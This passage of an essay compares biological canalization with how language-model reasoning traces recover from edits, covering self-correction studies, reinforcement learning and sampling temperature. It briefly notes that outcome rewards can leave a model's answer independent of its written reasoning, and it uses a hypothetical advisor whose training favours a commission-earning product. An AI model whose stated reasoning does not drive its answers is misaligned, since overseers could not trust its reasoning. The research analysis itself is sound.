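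| Prompt | It survives a change of wording | Reword the prompt but keep its facts and incentives |
| Prefix | It survives changes to the reasoning so far | Edit the trace midway and resample |

One of these claims can hold without the others. The invented model R, which copies its latest record, might keep copying after noise is added to its weights, yet editing a single sentence would reverse its recommendation. The edits by von Recum and colleagues therefore test only the last claim, and Gan and Isola's noisy copies test only the first.

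The analogy may not need a counterpart to the genotype. *A model of developmental canalization, applied to human cranial form* (Mitteroecker and Stansfield, 2021) distinguishes two meanings of canalization. In population genetics, it means that a gene variant has less effect than it otherwise would. In development, it means that an individual compensates for deviations from its own course, whatever caused them. The second meaning is the relevant one for a reasoning trace, because the weights and prompt stay fixed. The prefix corresponds to a partly developed embryo, and an edit corresponds to an injury rather than a mutation.

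They write developmental canalization as an equation:

next x − x = c − θ(x − μ) + ε.

Here x is a trait such as head size, μ is the individual's target, c is the change in the target during the step, and ε is a new random disturbance. The strength of canalization, θ, is the share of the deviation from the target that the individual corrects in one step. With θ = 0.3 and no new disturbance, a head 10 millimetres off target is 7 millimetres off a step later. With θ = 0, it stays 10 millimetres off, and later disturbances add to the deviation.

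Mitteroecker and Stansfield applied a model of canalization to repeated measurements of people as they grew. Canalization halved the variation in the size of the face and skull during the first five years of life, but the frontal sinuses showed no sign of it. Since traits of the same head can differ this much, a language model that reliably recovers its answers to mathematics problems does not necessarily recover its recommendations.

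### A fate that is held and a choice that is written down

Some cells keep their identity only as long as certain genes stay active. Sertoli cells support developing sperm in the testis, and granulosa cells support eggs in the ovary. *Sex Maintenance in Mammals* describes mice whose Sertoli cells lost the gene *Dmrt1* soon after the embryo's sex was determined. The testes developed normally at first, but two weeks after birth the supporting cells began to express *Foxl2*, a gene that promotes female development, and by four weeks most did. Deleting *Dmrt1* in adult testes also produced cells resembling granulosa cells. *Genomics of sexual cell fate transdifferentiation in the mouse gonad* concludes that these cells must actively maintain their sexual fate throughout life after birth.

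A language model's choice can last without any such upkeep. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a person with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and between resets they can read the board and add one word. If the advisor has written "I will recommend the note", those words are still there a thousand tokens later, which is enough for the choice to persist even with θ = 0.

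The contrast is less sharp than it first appears. *Developmental Transcriptional Networks Are Required to Maintain Neuronal Subtype Identity* found that most of the regulatory genes it examined in mature neurons no longer seemed to need the genes that had first switched them on. Continuing regulation is also different from a restoring force. A lamp needs a constant current to stay lit, but the current doesn't restore the lamp's brightness after someone dims it. The *Dmrt1* experiments show that the cell's fate needs continuing support, but not that a slightly displaced cell returns to its original state.

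Nor is the model's written record entirely passive, because the model rereads it at every step and may notice a mistake. Whether it does depends on its training. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 models without special reasoning training the same error in two places, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The blind spot is

1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

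A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its accuracy falls when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. A fall from 80 to 28 percent, for example, is a blind spot of 65 percent. The average over the 14 models was 64.5 percent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent, so the models could often correct errors that they otherwise left alone. Errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected were harder to catch. Even when Tsui presented these as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent.

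Reasoning models often reread their work but seldom change their answers. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight of these models wrote after first reaching an answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90 percent of the later passages that gave an answer repeated the previous one, right or wrong, and for most models fewer than 2 percent corrected a wrong one. These figures may understate the models' ability to correct themselves, because most first answers may have been right. Rereading raised accuracy by a total of 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. If three quarters of first answers were right, a gain of 3 points would mean that rereading corrected a net 12 percent of the wrong ones.

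A trace's earlier text can also bring it back to its task. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) cut correct traces at various points and inserted the first fifth of a trace that the same model had written for a different question. Models recovered least often when the insertion came at the start. When Li and Goyal kept the original trace's first paragraph, where models tend to restate the question, average recovery rose above 83.5 percent for 13 of the 15 models. The question was still in the prompt in both conditions, so the restatement itself must have helped correct the traces, somewhat as *Krüppel* and *knirps* help correct the border in the fly.

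Levy and colleagues also warn about editing the record. A program that computes a series of numbers could add 10 to each one when writing it and subtract the 10 whenever it reads it. An outsider who "corrected" one of these numbers would introduce an error. A model's sentences may likewise work differently for the model than for a human reader, which is another reason to force an answer after an edit and check that the edit had the intended effect.

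### Does training select for recovery?

Biologists still dispute whether selection has ever favoured canalization directly, as *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* points out. The question is easier to study in language models because researchers choose what to reward in training.

Many reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning on final answers. In a common version, the model writes a group of traces for one question, and a program gives each trace a score of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each trace then gets an advantage:

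advantage = (score − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

Training makes tokens more likely if they are in traces with a positive advantage and less likely if they are in traces with a negative advantage. If six of eight traces are right, each right one gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73.

A trace that takes a wrong turn by chance and recovers earns the same score as one that never went wrong, so this training does favour recovery. But the pressure is indirect. Let a be the chance that a trace never goes wrong and r the chance that it recovers if it does. Then

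chance of a right answer = a + (1 − a)r.

Raising the recovery rate r by 10 points adds 5 points to the success rate when half of all traces go wrong, but only half a point when 5 percent do. So as the model improves, its training rewards further gains in recovery less. Similarly, Rünneburger and Le Rouzic found that their simulated gene networks became far more robust when mutations were larger and more frequent.

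The same training doesn't reward returning to a wrong answer, since that scores 0. It also doesn't favour keeping an arbitrary choice. If the reward is the same for the note and the bond, all the scores in a group are equal and every advantage is zero. If the reward is higher for earning commissions, training favours ending with the note, even in traces that had chosen the bond. A tendency to keep the trace's own choice could still arise as a by-product, because a model that learns to ignore distractions in mathematics might also stick to any plan it has started. Running the two-way test with the advisor before and after such training could check this.

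Experiments confirm that reinforcement learning can improve recovery but doesn't guarantee it. On mathematics questions that all 15 of Li and Goyal's models could reliably solve, the average recovery rate was 74.9 percent. AM-Thinking-32B, which had gone through reinforcement learning and had the best benchmark score, recovered only 33.4 percent of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4 percent of the time. When Li and Goyal fine-tuned two small models on correct traces by AM-Thinking, both recovered less often than models trained on traces by other teachers. Reinforcement learning then closed this gap, raising recovery by 15.3 to 28.9 percent and benchmark scores by only 5.4 to 7.6 percent.

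Li and Goyal suggest this is because fine-tuning showed the models only successes, whereas reinforcement learning exposed them to failures. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) also cites evidence that reinforcement learning, and not fine-tuning, gives models a usable ability to correct themselves. That division seems too sharp, because Tsui's fine-tuning on 5,306 examples that contained corrections reduced the blind spot by 76 percent. The content of the examples may matter more than the training method. Adding more rereading to the examples isn't enough, though. Kang and colleagues found that models trained on traces with six candidate answers scored about 4 points higher than those trained on traces with one, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers.

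Reinforcement learning can also make a model's reasoning less varied while improving recovery. *BODHI* (Saha, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after this training. Given the same 200 partial mathematics solutions, the trained models produced fewer kinds of continuation. In mazes, Qwen3-8B's chance of backing out of a dead end rose from 0.7 to 15.4 percent. After a distracting step from another mathematics problem, two models reached the right answer 5.5 and 4.2 percentage points more often than before training. Some of this gain may reflect better mathematics rather than better recovery. Li and Goyal avoid this problem by testing only questions that a model can already solve.

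The maze results also show that narrowing doesn't explain all the training's other effects. When Saha and colleagues blocked all illegal moves, the version without reinforcement learning solved 62.6 percent of the mazes, while the version with it solved only 39.2 percent. The training had taught the model to avoid walls but had also made it neglect legal routes that would have worked.

Outcome training can also make a model robust by making its answer depend less on its reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that rewarding final answers doesn't ensure that the written reasoning influences them. A model whose answer doesn't depend on its written reasoning would pass many editing tests, because editing the reasoning wouldn't change the answer.

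The closest parallel to direct selection is a training method from Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026). *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* describes the self-correction that comes from ordinary outcome training as an incidental by-product. In the new method, one model plays two roles. As a polluter, it rewrites a short stretch of a correct reasoning trace and is rewarded if the continuation fails. As a solver, it continues from the corrupted text and is rewarded if it succeeds. At first the solver almost never recovered, so most groups of attempts had equal scores and provided no training signal. The researchers therefore also trained the model to imitate repairs it had written when shown the clean and corrupted versions side by side. Recovery improved in four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

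Even this method selects for the right answer, not for a return to the course the trace was following before it was corrupted. Training a canalized choice would require questions with two equally good answers and a reward for returning to the one the solver had picked before the corruption.

### Noise that can be switched off

Chance events in an embryo are physical, and no experimenter can remove them all. In a language model, the randomness comes from the sampler, and a setting called temperature controls how much there is. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token, so the advisor writes the same trace every time. A thousand identical recommendations would then not be evidence for or against canalization, because changing one sentence might reverse them all.

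Mitteroecker and Stansfield's equation shows why low variation among living things is just as ambiguous. If the variance of new disturbances, σ², and the strength of correction stay constant, the deviations settle at

variance = σ² / (θ(2 − θ)).

When undisturbed, a system with σ² = 0.75 that corrects half of its deviation at each step has a variance of 1, and so does a system with σ² = 0.19 that corrects only a tenth. But five steps after a push of size 1, the average deviation is 0.03 in the first system and 0.59 in the second.

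Temperature also changes the relative probabilities of tokens, as well as the amount of noise. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between two tokens' probabilities. If "note" has a 90 percent chance and "bond" 10 percent, the ratio goes from 9 to 81, and "note" rises to 98.8 percent. The choice looks more stable, although the model has gained no ability to correct deviations.

Controllable noise is, however, an advantage for experimenters. Levy and colleagues note that treating the random seed as part of the model's input makes each step deterministic. Researchers can therefore run a trace with and without an edit, using the same random numbers both times so that only the edit differs. Biologists cannot run the equivalent experiment, because they cannot grow the same embryo twice with the same chance events.

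*Incorporating stochastic gene expression, signaling-mediated intercellular interactions, and regulated cell proliferation* (2025) argues that in biology, too, noise prevents the landscape from being a general description of gene regulation. The paper recommends working directly with the rule that gives the direction of change at each point, which can still have attractors. A language model's lack of a literal landscape is therefore no objection to the analogy.

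### No generations within a trace

Natural selection requires individuals that reproduce and pass on their differences. A reasoning trace does neither, and traces sampled from the same prompt don't compete. Training is closer to natural selection because it compares traces and changes the weights that produce all later ones. Ideas about evolvability could therefore apply only across training, if at all.

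This matters less for developmental canalization. An embryo can recover from an injury without a population around it. Biologists need many embryos only to measure how reliably they recover, and resampling provides many continuations for the same purpose.

### The same edit under four descriptions

There are three simpler alternatives to canalization. The model may only be following the text already in its reasoning trace, it may be correcting errors, or training may have narrowed its output to a few favoured endings. The third describes only unedited traces. To predict what happens after an edit, it needs an added assumption, such as that the model draws again from its usual endings for that prompt.

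Suppose a researcher replaces the conclusion in a trace with a different one and lets the model continue. The model usually gets the question right, and the advisor's prompt leads to the note and the bond equally often.

| Description | Right answer replaced with a wrong one | Wrong answer replaced with the right one | Note replaced with the bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written record | Stays wrong | Stays right | Stays with the bond |
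| Error correction | Returns to the right answer | Stays right | Stays with the bond |
| Narrowing | Usually ends right | Usually ends right | Ends with the note half the time |
| Canalized choice | Returns to the right answer | Returns to the wrong answer | Returns to the note |

In Mitteroecker and Stansfield's equation, a written record has θ = 0. Error correction and a canalized choice both have a positive θ, but the target in error correction is the right answer for every trace, while the target in a canalized choice depends on what the trace had chosen. The spread among traces that are left alone could narrow from smaller disturbances alone.

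Most published tests use the first kind of replacement, for which three of the four descriptions predict nearly the same result. These tests rule out the plain written record description for most reasoning models on mathematics, but many of Tsui's models behaved much as that description predicts.

Another test by Li and Goyal resembles the second replacement. They took mathematics problems that models solved at most once in eight attempts and began the trace with part of a stronger model's correct reasoning. On problems that were hard for all ten models tested, none succeeded more than 9.2 percent of the time. Some of the inserted passages already contained the answer, but the models often rejected it and went on to a wrong one. The question itself must have caused these errors. They resemble a return to an earlier course, but they can't be canalized choices, because the model had written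 nothing before the passage.

The third replacement best separates the descriptions, provided that researchers make it in both directions, as in the two-way test.

### What the analogy still contributes

Biologists distinguish the average of a trait from how much it varies, and the same distinction is useful for traces. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy from 60 to 80 percent on clean traces and from 45 to 65 percent on edited ones. Editing a trace lowers accuracy by 15 points both before and after training, so the model has become no more robust.

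A choice between two products needs more care than head size, because its average fixes its variance. If the note has probability q, the variance is q(1 − q), which falls from 0.25 to 0.05 when q rises from 50 to 95 percent, whatever caused the rise. The useful quantity is how much q differs between edits:

total variance = average of q(1 − q) + variance of q between edits.

If two edits leave the note at 90 percent and two others leave it at 10 percent, the total variance is 0.25, and 0.16 of that comes from differences between the edits. If all four edits left it at 50 percent, the total would still be 0.25, but none of it would come from differences between the edits.

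Biology also has a baseline for robustness. Greenbury and colleagues compared real maps from genes to forms with random maps in which each form was as common as in the real map. In a random map, a mutation preserves a form about as often as that form occurs overall, so common forms look robust by chance. For the advisor, the baseline is how often it recommends the note when it starts fresh from the prompt. If that rate is 80 percent, then returning to the note 80 percent of the time after an edit is no evidence that the earlier reasoning held the choice in place.

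Measurement error can also look like a return to the target. Mitteroecker and Stansfield point out that an error in one measurement is usually gone in the next, so the individual seems to have moved back. If researchers select the traces in which an edit seemed to lower the note's probability most, they will tend to pick estimates that were too low by chance, and the next estimates will be higher even if nothing recovered. They can avoid this by using one set of continuations to choose the traces and another to measure the drop.
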